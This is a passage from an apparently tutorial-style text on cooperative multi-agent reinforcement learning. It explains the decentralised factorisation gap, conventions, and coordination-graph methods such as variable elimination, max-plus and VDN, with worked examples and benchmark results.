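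Even agents with the same information can choose incompatible actions. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in pathfinding, where agents on a grid must reach their own goals without colliding. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or waits. Many learned policies for this task imitate expert solutions.

In the smallest example, two agents, Blue and Red, start at opposite ends of a corridor one cell wide and must swap places. A side cell lets one of them step out of the way. At one point in the task, either agent can go while the other waits:

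| | Red goes | Red waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes** | collision | valid |
| **Blue waits** | valid | stall |

Suppose the expert uses each valid joint action half the time. Blue and Red then each go in half of the examples, so policies that imitate them perfectly give each a 50% chance of going. If the agents draw their actions separately, each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, and the team fails half the time. These failures come from drawing the two actions independently, since each agent has learned the right frequencies.

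With the expert's probabilities as *p* and the team's as *q*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence counts only the two valid joint actions, because the expert never uses the others:

½ log(½ / ¼) + ½ log(½ / ¼) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

Both agents would need to see the result of a single coin flip, which is one bit of information. Vyaltsev and colleagues prove that no factorised policy can come closer to the expert, however large its neural network. They call the remaining distance the decentralised factorisation gap.

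### Missing information and missing dependence

The gap has two possible causes. Let A be the expert's joint action and Aᵢ agent *i*'s part of it. Let X be everything the agents know between them when they act, Xᵢ what agent *i* knows and X₋ᵢ what the others know. The gap is

TC(A | X) + Σ I(Aᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ)

The total correlation *TC* measures how strongly the expert's actions still depend on each other once all the information is known. The mutual information *I* measures how much the others' knowledge would reveal about the action agent *i* should take.

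The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty and equals log 2 for a fair coin:

1. For any factorised policy, the average divergence is the sum of the agents' separate prediction errors, minus H(A | X). Agent *i*'s prediction error is the average of −log qᵢ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ), where qᵢ is its policy.
2. This error is smallest when the agent copies the expert's frequencies given what it knows. It then equals H(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).
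3. That uncertainty splits into a part that would remain with full information and a part that the others' knowledge would remove: H(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) = H(Aᵢ | X) + I(Aᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ).
4. Adding up over the agents gives the formula, with TC(A | X) = Σ H(Aᵢ | X) − H(A | X).

If Blue and Red both see the whole corridor, they lack no information. Each agent's action has an uncertainty of log 2. The joint action's uncertainty is also log 2, because either agent's action determines the other's. The total correlation is log 2 + log 2 − log 2 = log 2, which is the whole gap.

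Now suppose that a lamp decides who must go, and only Blue can see it. The lamp is on half the time, and the expert always obeys it. Anyone who knows the state of the lamp knows the joint action, so the total correlation is zero. Red cannot see the lamp and lacks log 2 of information. The gap and the failure rate are the same as before, but the remedies are different:

| | Both see everything, and the expert picks at random | Only Blue sees the lamp that decides who must go |
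|---|---|---|
| Missing dependence | log 2 | 0 |
| Missing information | 0 | log 2 |
| Valid joint actions when the agents imitate the expert separately | 50% | 50% |
| Would a message about what Blue sees help? | No | Yes |
| Would the rule "Blue always goes first" help? | Yes | No |

In the corridor without the lamp, Blue and Red can exchange observations for as many rounds as they like and still have no reason to prefer either option. A message helps if it reports a choice that Blue has already made, such as "I am going". Vyaltsev and colleagues also conclude that messages must carry the agents' random choices to create the missing dependence between the agents' actions. Learned architectures such as CommNet send summaries of what each agent knows and then let each agent draw its own action, so their messages supply missing information but don't create this dependence.

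### Revising intentions before acting

Decentralized Master-Mind, or DMM, makes provisional choices part of the messages. An agent's intent is a list of five numbers, one for each action. At every step, the agents choose their actions as follows:

1. Each agent starts with a random intent.
2. It sends its intent, together with a learned message, to as many as 12 neighbours within five cells.
3. From its observation and the messages it receives, its network computes a probability for each action. The agent draws one action from these probabilities as a provisional vote.
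4. It moves its intent a quarter of the way towards that vote.
5. All agents repeat steps 2 to 4, normally for four rounds in total. Each then takes the action with the highest number in its intent.

The random start breaks the tie. If Blue leans towards going and Red towards waiting, each can see this and strengthen its own choice. If both lean towards going, their random votes may soon differ, and each can respond to the difference. All agents act at once, so this method needs no fixed order, unlike methods in which agents choose in sequence.

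Vyaltsev and colleagues trained DMM and three earlier methods on the two expert solutions to the corridor. Agents in the earlier methods also exchange messages, but they draw their final actions separately. The researchers trained each method five times and sampled 1,000 joint actions from each trained policy:

| Method | Valid joint actions |
|---|---|
| LC-MAPF | 49.9% |
| MAGAT+ | 49.5% |
| HMAGAT | 50.3% |
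| DMM, 2 rounds | 83.7% |
| DMM, 4 rounds | 94.8% |
| DMM, 8 rounds | 99.6% |
| DMM, 12 rounds | 99.9% |

All the DMM results come from the same networks, trained with four rounds. With 12 rounds, the team let one agent go first 52.9% of the time and the other 47.0%, so it had not simply learned to favour one solution.

This result depended on expert help during training as well as on exchanging intents. The expert's action replaced an agent's vote at least 80% of the time, and the starting intent often leaned towards the expert's action too. When the researchers phased out this help before training ended, the share of valid joint actions fell to 50.1%. Early in training, votes are mostly noise, so neighbours learn little from them. RIAL's agents had a similar problem, since a message doesn't help until the receiver can use it.

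In another test, on trained agents in mazes, removing the learned part of their messages had little effect, but removing the intents sharply lowered the success rate of large teams. The rate fell about as much when agents kept updating their own intents but sent their neighbours only the starting ones. The agents had seen such intents in training, so unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation for this drop than it would be if zeros had replaced the intents.

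### Larger maps and a central collision check

On the POGEMA benchmark, the agents had no outside help avoiding collisions. DMM and LC-MAPF used the same basic network design and training data, and had similar numbers of parameters. DMM generally solved more tasks, although in some settings the two performed about equally. This comparison is the best evidence that exchanging intents helps beyond the corridor.

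After further training with reinforcement learning, DMM solved every warehouse task with 192 agents, while LC-MAPF solved 93.8%. On city maps with 256 agents, DMM solved 92.2% and LC-MAPF solved 80.5%. LC-MAPF did not receive this extra training, so these differences do not measure the effect of intents alone.

DMM's best-known result is on the MovingAI benchmark, where it solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks with up to 8,000 agents. The best search-based method solved 1,569. However, DMM had help from a centralised check that used all agents' positions to change moves that would cause collisions, and from a central rule that kept the team from returning to an arrangement it had already tried. HMAGAT, which did no better than chance in the corridor, solved 1,576 tasks with the same two aids. Most of these tasks can therefore be solved without coordinated intents if a central program corrects the agents'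 moves.

The collision check was also active in 16 runs on large mazes with 131,072 to 1,048,576 agents, and DMM brought every agent to its goal in all of them. In the million-agent runs, the collision rules with simple shortest-path preferences instead of DMM's proposals brought only 89% of agents to their goals within the step limit. DMM's proposals therefore mattered, but DMM alone cannot guarantee that agents avoid collisions. Vyaltsev and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system was not decentralised.

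DMM first learns from expert solutions which combinations of actions work, then improves its policy through reinforcement learning, comparing 24 attempts at the same task. It does not learn a value for any joint action. Its messages replace a central choice of joint action during execution, but not the expert's search for good combinations.

### When a convention is enough

A simpler solution in the corridor is for Blue always to go first. The team then never fails and needs no messages. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves more generally that if all agents share the full history, some deterministic joint policy earns at least as much as any policy with correlated random choices.

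The expected value of a random choice among joint actions is a weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A planner can therefore pick one best joint action for every history at the last step, then work backwards to the first. Each agent carries out its own part of each chosen joint action, so the team's policy is factorised.

The factorisation gap thus measures how well a team imitates the expert, not how much reward it loses. A team that always lets Blue go first never fails, but it gives zero probability to a joint action that the expert uses half the time, so its divergence is infinite. The divergence is only log 2 for a team whose two agents flip independent coins, even though that team fails half the time. Vyaltsev and colleagues say that their result concerns matching the expert's joint distribution, and they distinguish it from results about the reward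 a team can attain.

Agents don't need to choose randomly, even when they see different things, because every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy. A convention can therefore replace a shared coin flip. It can't replace shared information, however, and without that the team may earn much less, even with its best policy. In the lamp example, Red doesn't know whether the lamp is on, so its best fixed action is wrong half the time.

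Many common methods depend on agents learning a suitable convention. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) notes that agents in IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO draw their actions independently by design. Shared observations can still correlate their actions. For example, if Blue and Red see the same clock, Blue can go first in even minutes and Red in odd ones.

### When a convention breaks down

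A convention that gives agents different roles works only if they can tell which role is theirs. Suppose Blue and Red run the same network and receive identical observations. A deterministic policy then gives both the same action, so they either both go and collide or both wait and stall. If each independently goes with probability *p*, exactly one goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/2.

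*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) considers tasks in which exactly K agents must act. If each of ten agents acts independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly five act is at most 24.6%. The paper describes this as a limit on what independent policies can represent, but the limit depends on every agent having the same probability. If the agents are numbered, the rule "agents 1 to 5 act" always succeeds. This is why designers who train one network for the whole team often include each agent's number in its input.

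Agents must also follow the same convention. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a two-agent game with the same structure as the corridor. Agents with independent policies can learn an optimal joint action, but which one they learn may depend on their initial policies. A Blue agent from one team and a Red agent from another may therefore both have learned to go first. Each performs perfectly with its original partner, but they collide when they meet. If teams change their members, they need either a rule that covers all possible partners or messages that settle who goes first when the agents meet.

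Learning a convention can be hard. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022), ten agents have ten actions each and earn a reward only if they all choose different ones. Any fixed assignment of a different action to each agent solves the task. There are 3,628,800 such assignments among ten billion joint actions, so random play succeeds about once in 2,756 rounds. MAPPO still failed to learn any valid strategy without a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks.

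Part of the difficulty is that agents who explore separately do not control which joint actions they try. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) gives an example in which two agents choose A or B with equal probability. In four rounds, each joint action comes up once on average, but all four come up only 9% of the time, and A,A is missing 32% of the time. Each agent may have tried A twice and B twice, but only in the combinations A,B and B,A. If A,A is the best joint action, learning from these four rounds can make both agents less likely to choose A.

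More data eventually corrects the error. Agents can correct it faster by coordinating their exploration to try neglected joint actions more often. A team that will follow a simple convention during execution may therefore still benefit from choosing actions jointly during training.

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a team can lose in practice when its agents decide separately. Each agent decides when to inspect or repair its own part of a system with four deteriorating parts. The team is small enough for a planner to compute a near-optimal central policy for comparison. When the system needed all four parts to work, decentralised methods did 0.3% worse than the central policy on average. When one working part was enough, they did 10.3% worse on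 average, and the best of them did 6.3% worse.

A likely reason is that in a system that needs every part, each agent should keep its own part working whatever the others do. If one part is enough, the agents need to agree on which parts to maintain. Otherwise, they may all pay for repairs or all leave the work to someone else. The loss reflects both the missing dependence between the agents' actions and a difference in information, since the central policy uses information about all four parts while each decentralised agent acts on what it knows about its own. Despite these losses, the decentralised policies consistently did better than optimised rules of thumb for maintenance.

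## Coordination graphs: valuing small groups of agents together

A central policy can decide which agent repairs which part of a system, but someone has to find its joint action among all the combinations. The search becomes much cheaper if the team's value is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few agents:

Q(s, **a**) = Σ Qₑ(s, **a**ₑ)

The sum runs over small groups of agents *e*, and **a**ₑ is the group's part of the joint action. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, by Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, gives the example of a warehouse where the value of a section manager's stock order may depend on the sales manager's prices but not directly on the customer support team's choices. Those choices still matter, because they affect what the sales manager should do.

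A coordination graph has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that share a term in the team's value function. Suppose ten agents, each with five actions, form a chain in which each agent shares terms only with its neighbours. The value function needs nine tables of 25 entries, or 225 values per state, compared with 9,765,625 for a table of all joint actions. A graph without edges, with one function per agent, needs only 50 values, but it cannot represent that one agent's action is good only in combination with another's.

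### Eliminating agents one at a time

Variable elimination finds the greedy joint action from such tables without listing every combination. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, explain it with four agents whose value is

Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄)

The graph is a square, in which agents 1 and 4 sit at opposite corners and share no term. Suppose each agent can play A or B, and the tables contain these values:

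| Actions of the two agents, in the order above | Q₁ (agents 1, 2) | Q₂ (agents 2, 4) | Q₃ (agents 1, 3) | Q₄ (agents 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A, B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B, B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The highest entries in the four columns add up to 19, but no joint action reaches that total because Q₁ is highest when agent 1 plays A and Q₃ is highest when agent 1 plays B.

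Agent 4 goes first. Only Q₂ and Q₄ involve it, so its best action depends only on agents 2 and 3. If both of them play A, agent 4 adds 0 + 4 = 4 to the total by playing A and 5 + 0 = 5 by playing B, so it would play B. It works out its best reply to the other three combinations in the same way and stores the results in a new function, e₄(a₂, a₃). The team can now leave agent 4 out and maximize Q₁ + Q₃ + e₄.

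Agent 3 goes next and does the same with Q₃ and e₄, which gives a new function e₃(a₁, a₂). The table shows each agent's best reply, with the value of the new function in brackets:

| Agent | Replies to | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | agents 2 and 3 | B (5) | B (8) | A (6) | B (4) |
| 3 | agents 1 and 2 | B (10) | A (7) | A (11) | A (12) |

Agent 2 then maximizes Q₁ + e₃ for each action of agent 1. If agent 1 plays A, agent 2's best reply is A, for a total of 4 + 10 = 14. If agent 1 plays B, the best reply is B, for a total of 3 + 12 = 15. Agent 1 therefore plays B.

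The agents recover the joint action in reverse order. Agent 1 announces B, so agent 2 plays B. Agent 3's best reply to B,B is A, and agent 4's best reply to agent 2's B and agent 3's A is also A. The joint action B,B,A,A is worth 3 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 15, more than any other. The second best, A,A,B,B, is worth 14. No agent can improve on it alone, so a search that changes one agent's action at a time, unlike elimination, could stop there.

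With two actions per agent, elimination saves nothing, because it compares 8 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 22 sums and the team has only 16 joint actions. With ten actions each, it compares 2,110 sums instead of 10,000 joint actions, and the savings grow quickly in larger teams with few edges.

Each agent communicates only with the agents that its best reply depends on. Agents 2 and 3 shared no term at the start, but e₄ depends on both, so eliminating agent 4 adds an edge between them. Guestrin and colleagues point out that if all agents see the same state and know all the tables, each can run the whole calculation itself without messages. The agents then need a shared rule for breaking ties, as in the matching game.

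### What the shape of the graph costs

The new functions determine the cost. For a given order of elimination, the induced width is the largest number of agents that any new function depends on. In the square it is 2. With *m* actions per agent and an induced width of *w*, the largest step compares m to the power *w* + 1 sums. The table shows this for ten agents with five actions each, using the best order:

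| Graph | Edges | Stored values per state | Induced width | Sums in the largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Chain | 9 | 225 | 1 | 25 |
| Ring | 10 | 250 | 2 | 125 |
| Grid of 2 × 5 | 13 | 325 | 2 | 125 |
| Every pair connected | 45 | 1,125 | 9 | 9,765,625 |

Connecting every pair of agents adds little storage, but the search must again cover all 5¹⁰ joint actions. The first agent eliminated shares a term with all nine others, so its best action depends on all of theirs.

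The elimination order matters too. In a star-shaped graph, nine outer agents each share a term with one central agent. If the outer agents go first, the induced width is 1. If the central agent goes first, it has to prepare a reply to each of the 1,953,125 combinations of the others' actions. Guestrin and colleagues assume that the designer fixes the order in advance and that all agents know it.

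Large grids require a lot of computation in any elimination order. A 5 × 5 grid has an induced width of 5, so the largest step compares 15,625 sums, which is few compared with the team's roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ joint actions. For a 10 × 10 grid, the largest step compares nearly 49 million sums.

### Learning the local functions from one error

The tables so far were given. To learn them, the agents can use a version of Q-learning in which all local functions share one error. After the team takes joint action **a** in state *s*, receives reward *r* and reaches state *s′*, the method of Guestrin and colleagues works as follows:

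1. The agents run variable elimination on the new state to find V(s′), the value of its greedy joint action.
2. They add up their local values for the joint action they took, which gives Q(s, **a**).
3. They compute the shared error Δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, **a**).
4. Each agent *j* adjusts the weights of its own function: wⱼ ← wⱼ + αΔ · ∂Qⱼ/∂wⱼ.

If the local functions are tables, the last step adds αΔ to the one entry in each table that the team used. Suppose the four agents take B,B,A,A, which they value at 15. The reward is 5, the new state is worth 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The error is 5 + 0.9 × 20 − 15 = 8, so each of the four entries rises by 0.8, and the estimate for the joint action rises to 18.2. The estimate for B,B,A,B also rises, by 1.6, because it uses two of the same entries. Because one trial updates the estimates for several joint actions, the graph reduces the experience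 the team needs as well as the storage.

No agent needs the internal details of another agent's function, so one can use a neural network while another uses a table. Like most Q-learning with approximate values, the method is not guaranteed to converge.

Guestrin and colleagues tested the idea with a related method that learns from a fixed batch of experience. In their task, each agent decides at every step whether to reboot its own computer in a network. The team receives a reward of 1 for each completed job, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. With 18 machines there are 262,144 joint actions and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ states, but 10,800 samples of random play were enough to learn a good policy. Across networks of 3 to 18 machines, the learned policies came close to the theoretical maximum and did about as well as a planner that knew exactly how the network behaves. However,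 the researchers used that same knowledge to choose the features from which the local functions were built, which gave the learning method an advantage in this comparison.

The graph also lets a team choose at random without losing coordination. If the agents replace each local value Q by e^Q and each maximum by a sum, elimination draws a joint action with probability proportional to e^Q(**a**). Each agent draws its action given what the agents before it in the reverse pass have drawn, so the policy is not factorised. Suppose that in the corridor where either Blue or Red must go first, the two valid joint actions are worth 5 and the others 0. The agents then pick a valid joint action 99.3% of the time, and pick each of the two equally often. If they drew their actions independently with the same individual frequencies, they would fail half the time.

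A simpler way to use the graph is to make each agent a local joint action learner, which keeps a table of values for its own actions combined with those of its neighbours. In a ring of ten agents with five actions each, every agent has two neighbours and keeps 125 values. It treats all other agents as part of the environment and, like the joint action learners in the climbing game, weights its values by its beliefs about what its neighbours will do. This avoids elimination but brings back the averaging that led the learners in the climbing game away from the best joint action.

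### Max-plus: messages about the value of actions

When the induced width is too large for elimination, agents can use an approximate method called max-plus or max-sum. Neighbours repeatedly send each other one number for each action that the receiver could take. If the team's value is a sum of individual functions qᵢ and pair functions qᵢⱼ, the message from agent *i* to agent *j* is

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ qᵢ(aᵢ) + qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ] + cᵢⱼ

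The sum runs over all neighbours *k* of agent *i* except *j*, and the constant cᵢⱼ keeps the numbers from growing without limit. For each action aⱼ, the message gives the highest value that agent *i* and the agents connected to *j* through *i* can contribute. After some rounds, each agent picks the action that maximizes its own qᵢ plus the messages it has received.

If agent 3 leaves the four-agent example, agents 1, 2 and 4 form a chain with the tables Q₁ and Q₂. Agent 1 tells agent 2 that A is worth 4 and B is worth 3. Agent 4 tells it that A is worth 5 and B is worth 2. Agent 2 adds these to get 9 for A and 5 for B, so it plays A. Meanwhile, it combines agent 4's values with Q₁ and sends the result to agent 1, and combines agent 1's values with Q₂ and sends the result to agent 4. Agent 1 then finds that A is worth 9 and B 5, while agent 4 finds that A is worth 5 and B 9. Agents 1, 2 and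 4 therefore play A, A and B, the best joint action, which is worth 4 + 5 = 9.

On a tree, which is a graph without cycles, max-plus always finds the best joint action if there are no ties. A chain of ten agents needs at most nine rounds, each with 18 messages of five numbers. On a graph with cycles, a message can travel around and return to its sender, which then counts its own value twice. The messages may never settle, and if they do, the joint action may not be the best one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limitation in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, since the graphs their method learns may contain cycles.

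Max-plus messages are intermediate results of a search for the best joint action, whereas CommNet's messages summarise what each agent knows. Agents compute max-plus messages from the values of pairs of actions, so this communication depends on joint action modelling rather than replacing it. Under partial observability, agents also need to send messages about their histories, since a pair function usually takes both agents' histories as input.

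Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis combined max-plus with Q-learning in 2006, and later researchers used their work for traffic lights, among other tasks. According to *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they divided the team's value either by agent or by edge. The choice matters for agents with many neighbours. If an agent has four neighbours and everyone has five actions, a function of all their actions has 5⁵ = 3,125 entries, while four pair functions have 100 in total. The method used sparse graphs that the designer had to supply in advance.

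### When small groups are enough

Few real tasks have a value that is exactly a sum over pairs. To find out how much this matters, *Analysing Factorizations* trained small neural networks on games with a single step. The networks saw the rewards of 100,000 random joint actions and then had to rank all of them. The table shows how many of the optimal joint actions each method also ranked as optimal, averaged over ten runs:

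| Game | Optimal joint actions | Independent learners | Sum over all pairs | One output per joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, 6 agents | 20 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Dispersion, 12 agents | 924 | 187 | 924 | 210 |
| Firefighting, 6 agents | 779 | 700 | 779 | 656 |
| Aloha, 6 agents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Aloha, 12 agents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Climbing, 6 agents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, 6 agents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

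In the dispersion game, the agents should split evenly between two actions. In the firefighting game, they should spread out over burning houses, and the count covers every combination of fires. In Aloha, neighbouring islands should not broadcast at the same time. The remaining two games are larger versions of the climbing and penalty games.

The network with one output per joint action does well in small games, but in larger ones it gets too little experience to learn all its outputs. With 12 agents it has 4,096 outputs, while the 66 pair functions have 264 in total. Independent learners have even fewer, but they cannot represent the value of coordinating.

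The dispersion game shows why valuing pairs of agents can be enough even when the reward is not a sum over pairs. Its reward is the size of the smaller group, which depends on all agents at once. If each pair instead earns a point when its two agents choose differently, six agents earn a total of 0, 5, 8 or 9 points when the smaller group has zero, one, two or three members. The true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, but both sets of values rank the joint actions in the same order, so the team can use the pairwise totals to choose the best one.

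Sums over pairs of agents fail on the Platonia dilemma, in which six agents earn a reward of 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram, and nothing otherwise. Such a sum could rank the right joint actions first. For example, −(n − 1)², where n is the number of senders, can be written as a sum over pairs and is highest when n = 1. But training minimises the average error over all 64 joint actions, and the sum that does this gives a value of 3.0 when one agent sends and 5.6 when nobody does. The team would therefore send no telegram and earn nothing. Only one of the 64 joint actions has no sender, so a large error there barely affects the average. In the experiments, only networks that valued agents in groups of five solved the problem. These networks learned from random joint actions, whereas a team that acted on its estimates while learning would soon discover that sending no telegram earns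 nothing.

Larger groups are not always better. In the climbing game, summing values over pairs of agents found the best joint action, but summing over groups of three missed it.

Training the functions on a shared error also made a difference. The study included networks for pairs and triples, each trained to predict the whole reward alone, which is close to what local joint action learners do. None of these found the optimal joint actions in Aloha with six agents. Training the functions together lets each fit the part of the reward that the others leave unexplained.

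### Accuracy falls as teams grow

In 2020 Wendelin Böhmer, Vitaly Kurin and Shimon Whiteson introduced deep coordination graphs, which apply these ideas to tasks with many steps and large state spaces. By default, the graph connects every pair of agents. A single neural network computes all the pair functions, so the number of weights does not grow with the size of the team. Max-plus is then used to choose the joint action. According to Wang and colleagues, the method overcomes relative overgeneralization and gives competitive results in StarCraft battles.

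Connecting every pair of agents makes the value function as expressive as pairs allow, but it also creates the most cycles. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, measured the effect on max-plus. They generated complete graphs with random values for 2 to 18 agents with three actions each, ran 100 rounds of messages, and compared the result with a full search. This gave max-plus more time than earlier work, which had usually stopped before ten rounds. Over 1,000 random seeds, max-plus found the best joint action less often and lost more value as the number of agents grew.

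No other fast method can avoid this in general. Yang and colleagues prove that on complete graphs it is NP-hard even to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, whatever the number of actions.

Random values are a harsher test than learned values, which usually have more structure, but the same problem appeared in a game where the agents learned the values. Agents belong to groups of three, and in each play one group can receive a reward of 2.5 if all three members choose action B. Each choice of B reduces the reward by 0.5, so the best possible result is 1. Deep coordination graphs did well in small teams, but with five or more groups (at least 15 agents) they received little reward because their choice of joint action had become inaccurate. Such errors cause the team to collect worse experience and to learn from wrong estimates of V(s′).

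### Learning which edges to keep

One remedy is to remove edges that make little difference. Wang and colleagues measure how much agent *j* can affect agent *i* by the variance of their pair function:

ζᵢⱼ = max over aᵢ of Var[ qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ], with the variance taken over aⱼ

If one of agent *i*'s actions is worth 10 or 0 depending on which of two actions agent *j* takes, the variance is 25. If agent *j*'s choice doesn't change the value of any of agent *i*'s actions, the variance is 0 and the edge has no effect on agent *i*'s choice. At each step, the team keeps only a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest variance, and runs max-plus on the remaining graph.

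The best share of edges to drop depended on the task. It was 90% with 15 sensors tracking three targets, 80% in Aloha with ten islands, and only 30% in a version of the climbing game in which agents must walk to their chosen goal. Wang and colleagues found these shares by trying several for each task, so a team facing a new task would not know in advance how many edges it could drop.

On the sensor task, the sparse graphs also achieved higher rewards than complete ones. Wang and colleagues removed edges from a deep coordination graph trained on this task, and its performance did not change, so the pair functions had contributed nothing and the agents were in effect choosing separately. The complete graph did better on another task, in which groups of agents must reach a goal at the same time. In StarCraft, much of the sparse graphs' advantage came from a better way of representing actions.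 With the same representation, the complete graph learned more slowly but caught up after five million steps.

Yang and colleagues instead restrict the graph to a tree, so that they can compute the best joint action exactly. A tree over n agents has only n − 1 edges, too few to describe most tasks, but the team can use a different tree at every step. Their method treats the tree as one more action and looks for the combination of tree and joint action with the highest value. Ten agents can form 100 million different trees, so the method builds the tree one edge at a time, each time adding the edge that raises the value most. It may miss the best tree, but it finds the best joint action for the tree it builds.

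In the game with groups of three, this method reached the full reward of 1 even with 21 agents. A tree can contain at most two useful edges per group, or 14 in all, and by the end of training the chosen trees contained all 14. The method beat both deep coordination graphs and the sparse graphs of Wang and colleagues on three of the six coordination tasks in a benchmark. On the sensor task, its reward was more than twice that of the best alternative. Its advantage was largest where a failed attempt to coordinate carries a high penalty.

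A test on Aloha separates the effect of the graph from the effect of the search. Yang and colleagues gave a deep coordination graph the task's true structure, which contains cycles. With max-plus, its best performance was similar to that of the changing trees. With full search, the same graph did better than both the max-plus version and the changing trees. Even with the right graph, part of the reward depended on finding the best joint action.

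### Recent work and constraints

Researchers have since mostly looked for better graphs. Newer methods group agents before connecting them (2024), keep edges according to how much agents influence each other (2025), or learn how to build the graph (2025). *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which agents must also respect a constraint, such as avoiding collisions.

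Every pair of agents has two learned functions, one for the task and one for the constraint. When the team acts, it adds them up with a weight λ:

Q = Q_task + λ · Q_constraint

Suppose one action is worth 10 for the task and −5 for the constraint, and another is worth 9 and −1. The first is better at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.5 they are worth 7.5 and 8.5, so the second is better. The designer can therefore change λ to make the team more or less cautious without retraining the networks.

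The agents choose a joint action by running ten rounds of max-plus on the complete graph. Damping steadies the messages by making each new one a weighted average of the fresh value (70%) and the previous message (30%). Ten agents with 25 actions each have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions, but max-plus needs roughly 280,000 operations.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also bound the error in the team's value when each function is a table:

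error ≤ β/(1 − γ) + ε/(1 − γ) + O(1/√n)

Here β is the error from splitting the value into pairs, ε is the error from choosing the joint action imperfectly, which is zero when the graph is a tree, and *n* is the amount of data. At their discount factor of 0.99, the first two errors are multiplied by 100. Neural networks add another term. One source of β is that each pair learns separately, as if its two agents could always choose what is best for that pair. In the four-agent example, the pairs would aim for a value of 19, which no joint action can reach, when the best joint action is worth 15. Guestrin and colleagues avoid this by using a shared error, but their method has to search for the greedy joint action at every update.

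In the experiments, teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents had to spread out over as many landmarks without colliding. The table gives averages over two training runs. MAPPO agents act on separate policies, and MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a learned penalty for collisions. For deep coordination graphs and MAPPO, it shows the setting with the highest coverage:

| Agents | Method | Landmarks covered | Colliding pairs per step |
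|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Constrained graph, λ = 0 | 47.6% | 0.006 |
| 3 | Deep coordination graph | 24.2% | 0.032 |
| 3 | MAPPO | 10.9% | 0.008 |
| 10 | Constrained graph, λ = 0.2 | 27.6% | 0.107 |
| 10 | Constrained graph, λ = 1 | 21.8% | 0.053 |
| 10 | Constrained graph, λ = 2 | 12.2% | 0.034 |
| 10 | Deep coordination graph | 22.4% | 0.227 |
| 10 | MAPPO | 17.4% | 0.039 |
| 10 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 0.025 |

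With three agents, the constrained graph covered about twice as many landmarks as the best alternative and had fewer collisions, even when the constraint had no weight. Since the deep coordination graph also used pairs and max-plus, the difference must come largely from how the agents learned. One likely reason is that each pair received a reward for its own contribution to coverage.

The ten-agent results do not support Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' conclusion that their method dominates all the others. No setting of λ matched MAPPO on both coverage and collisions. MAPPO-Lagrangian was slightly better on both than the constrained graph at λ = 2, although its coverage varied so much between the two runs that the comparison means little. The ten-agent graph has 45 edges and many cycles, and max-plus becomes unreliable under these conditions. There are 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions, too many to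 search in full to check how often max-plus selected a good one.

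## Choosing together without listing every combination

Variable elimination and max-plus search for a joint action at every step, which becomes slow or unreliable when many agents depend on each other. A team can avoid this search by giving each agent its own value function and training all the functions on the team's reward. Agents can also choose one after another, or respond to the group as a whole instead of to particular partners. The computation these methods need grows far more slowly than mⁿ, but each method relies on an assumption about the task.

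### One value function per agent

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the team's value as a sum with one term per agent:

Q(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent *i*'s own history, and **h** is all the histories together. The method, known as VDN, amounts to a coordination graph without edges. It differs from independent learning because all the functions train on one shared error. As a result, only the sum of the functions estimates reward, not any single Qᵢ.

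To find the greedy joint action, each agent picks the action with its own highest value. This works because the sum satisfies a condition called individual-global-max, or IGM:

argmax Q(**h**, **a**) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

The condition requires each agent's own best action to be its part of the greedy joint action. This also helps during training, because every Q-learning update needs the highest value in the new situation.

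When agents see different things, the true values may make the condition impossible to meet. In the corridor with the lamp, for example, Red's function cannot depend on the lamp, because only Blue sees it.

### An additive fit to the climbing game

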